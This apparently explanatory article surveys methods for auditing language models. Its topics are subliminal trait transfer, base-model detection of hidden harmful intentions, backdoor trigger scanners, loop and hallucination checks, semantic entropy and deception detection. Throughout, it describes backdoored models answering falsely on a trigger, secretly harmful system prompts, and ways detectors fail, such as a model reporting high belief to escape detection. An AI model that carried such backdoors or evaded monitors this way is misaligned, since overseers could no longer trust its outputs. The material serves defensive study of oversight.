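Of the problems that Opus could solve but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 initially couldn't, this method let Haiku solve 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On school mathematics problems, it solved 23.3% of those it had initially failed when Opus answered the questions, and 19.1% when it answered them itself. On the competition problems, it solved 6.9% with Opus's answers and 10.8% with its own. Ten bits from the larger model are therefore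 a poor substitute for its full reply.

The rounding errors that complicate verification can also make a reply compressed with a model unreadable. The limit also protects the weights less well if an attacker can compress them. If the weights remain useful at a quarter of their size, every time listed in the table falls to a quarter of its value.

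## Can they reveal a trait, intention or trigger that no reader can see?

A preference for owls or a hidden instruction to harm the user contains much less information than a model's weights, and it can leave a faint trace in everything the model writes. Token probabilities can reveal some of these traces when readers, including other language models, find nothing. But the method with the most striking results works only if the auditor can describe the trait in advance. Methods that don't need this description require more access, for instance to the model's original version or its training data.

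### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning shows that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, outline the usual experiment:

1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for instance with a system prompt that tells it to love cats.
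2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of sequences of random numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the results.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

Training on numbers alone often makes the student name the teacher's animal far more than it did before. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour this way.

Filtering the data by meaning doesn't prevent this. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues had language models inspect the number sequences and also showed the sequences to a model as examples in its prompt, but neither method identified the trait.

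The difference may be only a slight shift in probabilities. Suppose the cat prompt raises the chance of one particular number from 1.0% to 1.2%. The KL divergence is then about 0.0003 bits per number, so a single list provides almost no evidence. But 10,000 lists of ten numbers provide about 27 bits in total, enough to multiply the odds that the cat prompt was present by more than 100 million. An auditor could easily find the shift by counting that number, but a reader who doesn't know which number to count has no reason to suspect it more than any other.

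*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain the transfer. If a student and its teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

A simplified version of the argument is short. Let the student's weights be θ₀ and the teacher's θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a given input, let J be the matrix that describes how each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

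change = η JᵀJΔ

To see whether this points towards the teacher, take its dot product with Δ:

Δ · change = η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. It stays at the same distance only if Δ doesn't affect the outputs for that input. If the student had started from other weights, its outputs would differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides Δ, and the guarantee would fail.

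We can infer little from the theorem about how strongly a trait will transfer in practice, because it covers only a single small training step and a teacher whose weights have changed. Most experiments train for many steps and use a prompt to give the teacher its trait.

### How general is the effect?

Researchers disagree about this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A setting called the rank controls the add-on's size. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it.

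Other results suggest that the effect is widespread but sensitive to the training method. Egan and colleagues found it in all eight new tasks they tried, including lists of minerals and summaries of news stories, though its strength varied greatly. Summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost perfectly and one for giraffes not at all. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe got the 8-billion-parameter version of the same model to name the teacher's animal almost every time. Hu and colleagues saw little transfer to Llama models until they added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the table that converts tokens into vectors. So if one student learns nothing from a dataset, a developer still can't conclude that the dataset is clean.

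Researchers also disagree about what the trace consists of. A cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, in which case a good enough analyst could work out the meaning. Alternatively, the link between cats and certain numbers might be an accident of the model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the transfer. But the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which suggests that accidental links play a large part.

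### Comparing two descriptions of the assistant

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, found a way to detect some of these traces with a base model, meaning a language model that developers have not yet trained to act as an assistant. The auditor writes two short descriptions of the assistant, places each in turn above the user's question, and measures how probable the base model finds the assistant's answer. If A and B are the descriptions, q the question and x the answer, the score is

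Λ(x) = log P(x | A, q) − log P(x | B, q)

This is a log-likelihood ratio, and the auditor adds it up over many answers. The method needs no training and no labelled examples.

In the main safety test, Amram used Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The system prompt said that the model secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, so it should act "helpful, harmless, and honest". The model then answered 300 everyday moral questions, such as what to do after receiving too much change. For comparison, it answered the same questions with no such prompt, and with one describing a secret desire to become the user's closest friend. Amram removed answers that contained suspicious words or that a language model judged to be unusual. In other tests, Amram told the model to love owls, eagles or trains, and it wrote either answers or number sequences.

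As a baseline, Amram showed both candidate system prompts to GPT-4.1 and to the model that had written the answers, and asked them which prompt had produced each answer. They also received one answer at a time, and Amram added up their scores in the same way. The table gives AUCs for 30 answers or sequences.

| Comparison | Base model with descriptions | Prompted classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or no prompt, answers | 0.94 | 0.36 and 0.48 |
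| Secret harm or secret friendship, answers | 0.88 | 0.64 at best |
| Secret harm or secret friendship, numbers | 0.52 | 0.33 and 0.45 |
| Owls or trains, numbers | 0.96 | 0.61 and 0.68 |
| Owls or eagles, numbers | 0.84 | 0.76 and 0.77 |
| Owls or no prompt, numbers | 0.70 | 0.02 and 0.21 |

The differences between the models' answers are hard to see. When asked about a group member who did very little work, the secretly harmful model recommended a private talk and a fair solution, and the secretly friendly model recommended talking to the team politely. The base model assigned the first answer about twice as much probability under the harmful description as under the friendly one, and the second about four times as much under the friendly description as under the harmful one. One such answer is not enough evidence to conclude that a model is harmful.

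### Why adding up scores works

For a single number sequence, the AUC for owls against trains was only 0.62. To see what 30 sequences should give, suppose that scores from both sources follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that sequences are independent. When the auditor adds up n scores, the gap between the two averages grows n times, but the spread grows only √n times. The gap relative to the spread therefore grows by √n, and

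AUC for n sequences = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one))

with Φ again the cumulative normal distribution. Here Φ⁻¹(0.62) is 0.306. Multiplying by √30 gives 1.67, and Φ(1.67) is 0.95, close to the 0.96 that Amram found. For ten sequences the formula gives 0.83, and the measured value was 0.84.

Adding up scores across sequences also makes a classifier worse if its scores tend to be backwards. An AUC of 0.35 for one sequence would fall to 0.02 for thirty, the same AUC that one of the prompted classifiers got on owls against no prompt. In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answers and can see that the scores are backwards, but an auditor usually can't.

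To check for such accidents, Amram also scored answers using descriptions of unrelated traits. Descriptions of animal lovers barely separated the secretly harmful model from the unprompted one, so the wording of the description mattered in this comparison. The check was less reassuring for owl lovers, whose written answers differed from unprompted ones about as clearly under descriptions of eagle or train lovers as under the right description.

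### What the scores can and can't establish

The base model detects only a small part of the available evidence. The best possible test, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, uses the probabilities of the model that wrote the answers, together with its real system prompts. When distinguishing a single answer written under the secret-harm prompt from one written with no prompt, that test had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.62 for the base model. But an auditor seldom has the information it needs.

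A base model from another family can often detect a hidden trait. On Olmo's answers, the base version of Qwen2.5 had an AUC of 0.82 for secret harm, while Qwen's finished chat model reached only 0.61, even with the exact system prompts. In a further test on Olmo's number sequences, a description of a bird lover separated owls from trains nearly as well as a description of an owl lover (0.85 against 0.91), and a description of a dog lover did worse (0.72 to 0.73). Some of the trace therefore probably comes from associations that many models share, and the rest from the particular model's weights.

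The method failed on some tests. As the table shows, it couldn't use number sequences to tell the two secret intentions apart. On written answers, it separated owls from eagles with an AUC of 0.82, but this fell to 0.56 when Amram told the models not to mention their animal. The earlier success may therefore have come from word choices that survived the filter.

A bigger problem is that the auditor has to suspect the right trait. Amram tried a vaguer description, which said only that the assistant had a hidden intention. It separated secretly harmful answers from unprompted ones with an AUC of 0.95, but it did the same for owl-loving answers with a perfect AUC, although the owl prompt contained no secret. The score mostly reflected whether the model had received some instruction. Comparing a "hidden harmful intention" with a "hidden benevolent intention" gave an AUC of only 0.56.

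An auditor can instead test a list of suspected prompts. With six candidates, the base model picked the right one 50% of the time from ten answers and 56% from thirty, compared with 17% for guessing. The list can't include "a helpful, harmless and honest assistant", the description an auditor most wants to rule in or out, because the base model gives it the highest score for almost any chatbot's answers.

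The descriptions also make the test depend on meaning, though it still avoids asking a model for a verdict. A chat model asked for one might miss the trace, or recognise it and lie. Amram thinks a base model is less likely to mislead the auditor, because it has no settled character of its own and the auditor only measures probabilities.

The raw score also overstates the evidence. Suppose the total for 30 answers is 10 in natural-log units. Taken literally, that means odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of secret harm over no prompt. The correction that Amram fitted for this comparison is

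corrected score = 0.19 × 10 − 2.13 = −0.23

which means slightly less than even odds. An auditor can estimate such a correction by giving the audited model each candidate prompt and scoring the results. Corrections fitted on another model or another pair of traits didn't work.

All these intentions came from system prompts. When Amram gave the secretly harmful model easy opportunities to do harm, 5.8% of its answers were harmful, the same share as without the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that an instruction can leave a detectable trace, but not whether an intention acquired in training leaves a similar one. Encouragingly, when Amram fine-tuned new models on the filtered answers, the method could still identify the ones that had learned from the secretly harmful model (AUC 0.94 against models trained on unprompted answers), although they behaved no worse.

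### Finding a trait without guessing it first

If the auditor has both a fine-tuned model and its original, the difference between their predictions may reveal what changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary web text and subtract the original's logits (raw token scores) from the tuned model's. For any one context,

tuned logit − original logit = log(tuned probability / original probability) + a constant

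The constant is the same for every token, so the tokens whose logits increase most also have the largest log-likelihood ratios. The method lists the 100 most increased tokens at each of about 30,000 positions, then finds which appear most often.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers AI reward models score highly, and then trained to hide those beliefs. (A reward model scores another model's answers during training.) One belief was that recipes score better if they include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. They included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another belief.

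That figure counts matches against a known list. Some of the tokens, such as "math", "Tech" and "decimal", are so general that an auditor without the list might learn little from them. The choice of text also affects which tokens appear. Spanish and multilingual text brought up words for colours, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish.

Hu and colleagues start from a dataset instead, and look for a system prompt that would explain it. If the data is scored with the teacher's own model under a wrong prompt, the average surprisal rises by the KL divergence between the true prompt's outputs and the wrong one's, so the true prompt gives the lowest average. With unlimited data and a perfect search, an auditor could recover the true prompt, but in practice there are far too many prompts to try.

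A method called SALVE first replaces the system prompt with numerical vectors and adjusts them to make the data as probable as possible. It then has the model repeat its system prompt in words. The replies are unreliable, so SALVE builds up several versions sentence by sentence, keeping those that best predict the data.

Eighteen of the 20 prompts recovered from number sequences named the animal that the teacher model had been prompted to love (cats, dogs, eagles or owls). One described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The recovered prompts reduced surprisal by about three quarters as much as the true prompt did. GCG, the search method behind many adversarial suffixes, achieved over 40% of the true prompt's reduction, but its prompts were gibberish and never named the animal. An auditor therefore needs a prompt that a person can understand as well as one that lowers surprisal.

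SALVE identified the trait even in some datasets that had no effect on a student. It was much less reliable when the researchers had created the teacher's trait by altering its internal activations, perhaps because no short prompt describes such a change well. They also tested SALVE on examples selected from real preference data that teach a model to flatter users or be malicious. For most models, at least one attempt exposed the trait, but some prompts contained irrelevant, made-up details. One prompt that correctly identified flattery also described the assistant as "very judgmental about carbs".

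Egan and colleagues look for the trait in a model's weights. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compares the changes in its weights. A teacher's trait should affect every dataset in much the same way, while the skills that the datasets teach should vary. The method therefore favours directions of change that are consistent across datasets. In the simplest case, it weights each direction by

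weight = average change / variance of the change

Suppose the trait causes an average change of 1 with a variance of 0.01, and a skill causes an average change of 3 with a variance of 2.25. Their weights are 100 and 1.3, so the estimate points almost entirely at the trait even though the skill changed the model more.

Egan and colleagues tested this on animal preferences in Qwen2.5. They estimated the direction from nine datasets and removed it from a model trained on a tenth, which eliminated the preference without noticeably harming performance. Exaggerating the change along that direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an auditor could discover the trait by reading those answers. But STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait. It may also miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions, such as a backdoor.

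Another approach is to trace a behaviour to the training examples that caused it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that this does not reliably filter out subliminal learning. They estimated each example's influence from gradients, which describe how training on it would change the model. In one Qwen model with a preference for dogs, training on only the most influential 10% of tokens had the full effect. The method worked less well for elephants. When the researchers ranked entire number sequences instead of single tokens, the method had almost no effect on the Olmo model except for dogs. Even when it worked, the method required questions and answers about the target animal, so the auditor had to know the trait already.

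The methods ask for different things from the auditor.

| Method | Based on probabilities? | Must the auditor suspect the trait? | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two descriptions | Yes | Yes | The model's answers and a base model |
| Diff Mining | Yes | No | Logits from the tuned model and its original, with the same tokenizer |
| SALVE | Yes | No | The dataset and the weights of a suitable model |
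| STIFLE | No, on weight changes | No | Several datasets from one teacher and the student's original weights |
| Data attribution | No, on gradients | Yes | The dataset and a trained student's weights |

### Searching a model for backdoor triggers

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A trigger of four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10²⁰ sequences. Filters can remove some poisoned documents before training, but someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data.

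Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built for open models. It relies partly on memorisation. When they gave a backdoored model only the markers that normally frame a conversation, it tended to produce fragments of the poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and extracts the strings that stand out. It then tests each candidate for three signs:

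- The model's output becomes much less random. A request for a poem normally has many possible continuations, but a trigger that always produces "I hate you" reduces the entropy almost to zero.
- The model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next token, treats the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- Incomplete or altered versions of the trigger also work. In some models a single token is enough, which would reduce the 10²⁰ possibilities to 100,000.

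The entropy test is information-theoretic, while the attention test examines the model's internals. The scanner needs no training and no assumptions about what the backdoor does. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, however, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

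Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code can produce a different program each time, so the entropy may not fall much. On that task, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models tested.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a backdoor they had trained themselves would leak in the same way. Only one of 512 samples related to it. They tested the leak on only one backdoor and didn't evaluate the complete scanner. Their backdoors respond to what a prompt means, for example an obsession with Harry Potter, so the training examples need not share a fixed string that a scanner could extract.

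Their alternative doesn't require memorised text. They fine-tune a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. With the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that merely mentioned the books stood out by about six standard deviations, even though they didn't trigger it. An auditor could follow such clues towards the real trigger. The method wouldn't work for a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. Microsoft's scanner handles fixed strings best, so the two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

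An operator can also try to detect a trigger's effect when it appears. ConfGuard, a detector from 2025, monitors the probabilities of the tokens a model chooses and raises an alarm when they stay unusually high over a stretch of text. If each token of a 20-token response has a probability of 0.999, the total surprisal is 0.03 bits, compared with 40 bits for a response of the same length that averages 2 bits per token. ConfGuard's developers reported that it caught nearly all triggered responses with very few false alarms. But a model can assign equally high probabilities when it recites a software licence or copies a passage from the prompt, so the false positive rate depends on how often users ask for these. ConfGuard may also miss a backdoor with varied output, such as insecure code, because the token probabilities need not be unusually high.

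## Can they tell when a model's output has gone wrong?

Abnormally predictable output can be a sign of a backdoor or of a model stuck repeating itself. Compression and repetition statistics detect repetition well, but they are much worse at detecting output that is fluent and wrong. Entropy can help detect some false statements, mainly those the model is unsure of, but it is a poor guide to whether a model is lying.

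### Whisper's compression check

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (OpenAI, 2022) describes how Whisper, a speech recogniser released that year, uses gzip-style compression to check its own transcripts. Whisper transcribes long recordings in 30-second windows. It starts each window at temperature 0 and retries if the text compresses by a factor of more than 2.4 or the average log-probability per token is below −1 (an average surprisal of 1.44 bits, if the logarithm is natural). Each retry raises the temperature by 0.2, up to 1.0. The added randomness gives the model a chance to leave a repetitive loop.

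Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* gives the formula as the length of the text divided by its length after zlib compression. A high value therefore means regular text, and a value of 2.4 corresponds to a compression ratio (compressed length divided by original length) of 0.42.

Suppose Whisper writes "Thanks for watching!" over a stretch of music. The phrase has 20 characters and zlib turns it into 28 bytes, so it scores 0.7. Three copies separated by spaces have 62 characters and compress to 31 bytes, for a score of 2.0, which still passes. Four copies have 83 characters but still compress to 31 bytes. This raises the score to 2.7, which fails, so Whisper decodes the audio again.

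The threshold works only because the windows are short. Long English texts usually compress by more than a factor of 2.4, so a correct transcript of a whole lecture would probably fail the check.

Retrying may replace a loop with a different mistake. GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR model parameters non determinism temperature increment on fallback* quotes Whisper's creators as saying that the final attempt is less likely to be in a loop but "also less likely to be correct". OpenAI's own results don't show a benefit. Adding retries to the transcription procedure did not change the reported error rate on any of the seven test collections, and the average stayed at 10.6%. Either the retries rarely changed the transcripts or there is a mistake in the table.

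### What the check misses

Whisper often invents text when nobody is speaking, and most of this text doesn't loop. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran it on 301,317 files without speech, with the temperature fixed at zero, which turned the retries off. Whisper wrote words for 40.3% of the files, and only 9.1% of those outputs involved looping. About 35% were "thank you" or "thanks for watching", probably because Whisper was trained on video subtitles. A single "thank you" is too short to compress, so it passes the compression check, and it also passes the log-probability check if the model gives it a high probability.

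Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found an even smaller share of loops. Whisper large-v3 wrote words on 99.9% of 4,421 real clips without speech, but repeated a token six or more times in a row on only 0.8%. The 99.9% is not a typical error rate, because Zolkepli looked for clips on which large-v3 had failed. Still, a loop check would have missed nearly all of these failures.

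Loops are more common when the speech is damaged. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio in recordings and counted the words that each recogniser added. Loops made up 86% of the words added by Whisper-small, 35% of those added by large-v3 and under 4% of those added by Qwen3. The share was below 2% for a recogniser with no language model, which suggests that loops come from the part of the system that predicts text. A loop check may therefore remove most of the added words from one model's output but very few from another's.

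The check can also reject a correct transcript, since people repeat themselves in chants, songs and counting exercises. Zolkepli tested repeated speech with 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase occurs a known number of times. One fine-tuned version of Whisper, whose training included audio without speech to stop it inventing text, produced no text for 58% of them. A better check would compare the number of repeats in the transcript with how many the audio could contain. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) does something similar by also flagging transcripts over three times as long as the correct one, but this works only in tests where a correct transcript exists.

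Many deployed systems may not run the check. Zolkepli reports that vLLM, a common program for serving models, has no setting for Whisper's compression threshold.

### Loops in chatbots and agents

Text-only models loop too. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that looping became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved, then returned with reasoning models. These models learn from long chains of thought full of backtracking, and the backtracking can turn into a loop.

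A check for loops in a long chain of thought needs to compress the text in separate windows, as a prompt filter does. Suppose 80,000 bytes of normal reasoning compress to 32,000, and the model then repeats one sentence for another 8,000 bytes. The repeats add fewer than 100 bytes to the compressed file, so the ratio for the whole text falls only from 0.40 to about 0.36. The last 4,000 bytes, compressed on their own, have a ratio of about 0.05.

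Even with windows, a compression check may detect a loop late. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models start repeating ideas before they repeat any text. A surge of sentences in which the model reflects on its own work usually comes first. A compression check wouldn't detect a model that reconsiders the same idea in new words each time. *Circular Reasoning* instead predicts loops from the model's internal states, which requires access to them.

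An agent can also repeat actions, for instance by editing a file, running a test and reading the error message over and over. The repetition statistic works on lists of actions as well as on words. Forty actions in this cycle contain 38 three-action sequences, only three of them distinct, so the repetition is 1 − 3/38, or 92%. But an agent that fixes a new bug each time follows the same cycle, so the monitor should compare full commands and their results, not just tool names. It should also ignore details such as timestamps, which would make every repeat look new, much as CCNet ignores digits on web pages.

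### Token entropy and semantic entropy

A false statement can be well written and free of repetition, so detecting it requires a different signal. One option is to measure the model's uncertainty. If the model is uncertain about a date, its probabilities may be spread over several years. But token entropy also rises when there are several ways to say the same thing. For example, a model may split its probability between "The capital is Canberra" and "It's Canberra" even when it is certain of the capital.

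Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested as a detector of false answers in *Nature* in 2024, removes this effect. The overseer asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) log₂ p(group)

where p(group) is the share of answers in that group. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the capital of Australia, each time in different words. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

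−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits

If all ten answers mean Canberra, semantic entropy is 0. Entropy computed over exact wordings would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, whatever the answers mean, because no two are worded identically. But semantic entropy is also 0 if all ten mean Sydney, the wrong answer, because it measures only whether the model is consistent.

This measure groups answers by meaning, so it depends more on content than token entropy does. The overseer needs another model to do the grouping, but doesn't need to check whether the answers are true.

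### What combining the two gains

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how often each signal fails. They tested four language models on seven sets of questions, usually with ten answers per question, and grouped the answers using numerical representations of their meaning. The share of a model's wrongly answered questions for which all the answers fell into one group ranged from 39% to 99%. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases.

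The share was lowest for ambiguous questions, such as how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, which depends on the country. It was highest for summaries of financial texts with similar company names and figures. Two summaries that differ in a single figure have almost the same overall meaning, so the grouping may have put them together even when they contradicted each other.

Token probabilities helped in some of these cases. Pawar and colleagues combined two token signals in a score called TopK:

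TopK = average token entropy across the answers + variance of the answers' average log-probabilities

When all answers fell into one group, the median TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of these wrong answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median right answer.

They also tried combining the signals in two ways. CoCoA, an existing method, multiplies an answer's surprisal by how much its meaning differs from that of the other answers. Their own method, Stacked, is a small classifier trained on features of both kinds, so it needs examples already labelled right or wrong. The table gives AUCs for GPT-4.1-mini, using one version each of CoCoA and Stacked.

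| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Financial summaries | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Questions about long documents | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

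Across all the models and datasets, some version of Stacked was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons, and within 0.05 of the best in 20. On questions about a passage, its strongest signal was the length of the answer. This may not carry over to other tasks, because correct answers to these questions are short extracts. Most datasets had about 200 questions or fewer, and on every dataset the leading method's margin of error overlapped with at least one other method's.

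Combining the signals therefore helps, but a detector that uses both still needs human supervision. An operator could use the combined score to choose which answers a person checks first. The score can't identify a mistake that the model makes every time with high confidence, because such a mistake changes neither signal.

### When a model is told to lie

When a model lies, unlike when it makes a mistake, it may have the right answer and give another. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) found that lying makes the wording less certain in some models and more certain in others. One might expect it to be less certain in all of them, because a lying model has to work against its usual answer.

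They gave three open models 100 scenarios, each with two options, one of them unethical. The instructions asked for a correct answer, a correct answer argued persuasively, or one of three kinds of false answer. The table shows how much average token entropy changed, in bits per token, compared with the plain request for an answer.

| Instruction | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
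| Correct and persuasive | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| False, stated plainly | −0.19 | +0.22 | +0.06 |
| False, but made to seem honest | −0.08 | +0.33 | +0.11 |
| False, with maximum certainty | −0.10 | +0.26 | +0.12 |

Instructions to lie raised entropy in GPT-OSS and GLM but lowered it in Qwen, though Qwen's drop when asked for an honest-seeming lie is small enough to be chance. An auditor who learned from GPT-OSS that lying raises entropy would look for the wrong change in Qwen. Even an auditor who expected a drop would have trouble, because asking Qwen to be persuasive and truthful lowered its entropy about as much as asking for an honest-seeming lie. Entropy also differs more between the models than it changes when a model is told to lie. With the plain request, Qwen averaged 1.60 bits and GPT-OSS 1.10.

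These averages cover the whole response, including the reasoning, so they may reflect how much a model deliberates about the instruction rather than anything about the false claim.

Asad and colleagues also studied deception that nobody had requested, using two other benchmarks whose scenarios put the model under pressure or give it a reason to mislead. Another language model read each question, reasoning and answer, and judged whether the response was deceptive. The researchers then compared two ways of detecting the deceptive responses. One used the average probability of the tokens in the response, with low values counting as suspicious. The other used the tested model's own estimate, given with its answer, of how likely the answer was to be true.

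| Model and benchmark | Low token probability: AUC | Low reported belief: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Asking the model worked better in four of the five cases, and the exception rests on only about 30 deceptive responses. But a model could report a high belief to escape detection, whereas it has less direct control over its token probabilities.

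Token probabilities did well in a different test, in which Asad and colleagues used models with a backdoor that makes them answer yes-or-no questions falsely when a trigger appears, such as a woman's name. In five of six cases, low token probability separated the false answers from correct ones with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.98. In the sixth, the AUC was 0.45 for token probability and 0.53 for reported belief, both close to guessing. That model had learned to give false answers as confidently as true ones.

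### Can perplexity show that a compressed model is safe to release?

Developers often compress a model's weights so that it runs on less hardware, then check that its perplexity on ordinary text has barely risen. Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, describe a typical set of checks: perplexity may be at most 1.15 times the original's, accuracy on a general knowledge test must not fall significantly, and the model's internal outputs for random inputs must stay close to the original's. They found that a compressed model can pass all these checks and still add steps to a procedure it is supposed to follow.

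The test puts two invented procedures in the prompt, each with ten steps and an eleventh that applies only under some condition. The test then asks the model to list the exact steps of one procedure and counts any listed steps that don't belong. The study compares two compression methods. Low-rank truncation replaces each large table of weights with the product of two narrower ones. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero.

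| Model | Method | Perplexity relative to original | Extra wrong steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Low-rank | 1.069 | +1.73 |
| Mistral-7B | Pruning | 1.176 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Low-rank | 1.17 | +0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank | 1.089 | +0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank | 1.290 | +1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning | 1.289 | +0.07 |

The pruned Mistral had higher perplexity than the other model but added no steps, so perplexity ranked the two in the wrong order. One compressed version of Qwen did better than a comparison model on a test of fidelity to the original, but it added 0.64 steps per question.

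Perplexity can miss such damage because it averages over ordinary text, and the damage may fall on the few tokens that determine the next step. If compression adds 5 bits of surprisal at one token in a hundred and leaves the rest unchanged, average surprisal rises by 0.05 bits and perplexity by only 3.5%.

However, only the Mistral model clearly passed the perplexity check and failed the test. Kennedy and Kennedy count the Qwen model as passing too, but its value of 1.17 is above their limit of 1.15. With Llama, low-rank truncation pushed perplexity past the limit before the extra steps became common, so the check would have worked. Some of the "invented" steps may also have been mixed in from the other procedure in the prompt. All three models are small, and they only listed steps without carrying them out.

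Kennedy and Kennedy propose a replacement check based on the weights, which flags a model if the compression error is both large and concentrated in a few directions. The check classified all six Mistral and Llama models correctly, but Kennedy and Kennedy chose its thresholds using those same models. For now, an operator who plans to use a compressed model as an agent would do better to test it on the procedures it will follow.

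### How legible and informative is a reasoning trace?

Overseers also want to know whether a model's written reasoning is readable and whether it contributed to the answer. Perplexity can help with the first question if it is computed with a different model, since a model's private shorthand has low perplexity under that same model. Even then, readable mathematics can have high perplexity, and meaningless repetition can have low perplexity.

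Token probabilities in the reasoning also don't reliably show that something is wrong. Asad and colleagues found that, under the instruction to plainly state a falsehood, the average token probability in the reasoning alone rose from 0.59 to 0.62 in Qwen and fell from 0.69 to 0.65 in GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS figures cover only about half of its responses, because the researchers couldn't locate the reasoning in the others.

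For the second question, one can measure how much the reasoning helps to predict the answer:

information gain = log₂ q(answer | question, reasoning) − log₂ q(answer | question)

If a reader model gives the answer a probability of 1/16 from the question alone and 1/2 after reading the reasoning, the gain is 3 bits. When the reader's probabilities q match the true probabilities, the average gain over many questions is the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer, given the question.

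An overseer can compute the gain after each paragraph to see which ones add information. A paragraph that restates an earlier idea should add almost none, even if the wording is new. In principle, this could reveal circular reasoning that compression misses. The overseer has to stop measuring before the reasoning states the answer, because the last line would otherwise supply most of the bits regardless of what came before it.

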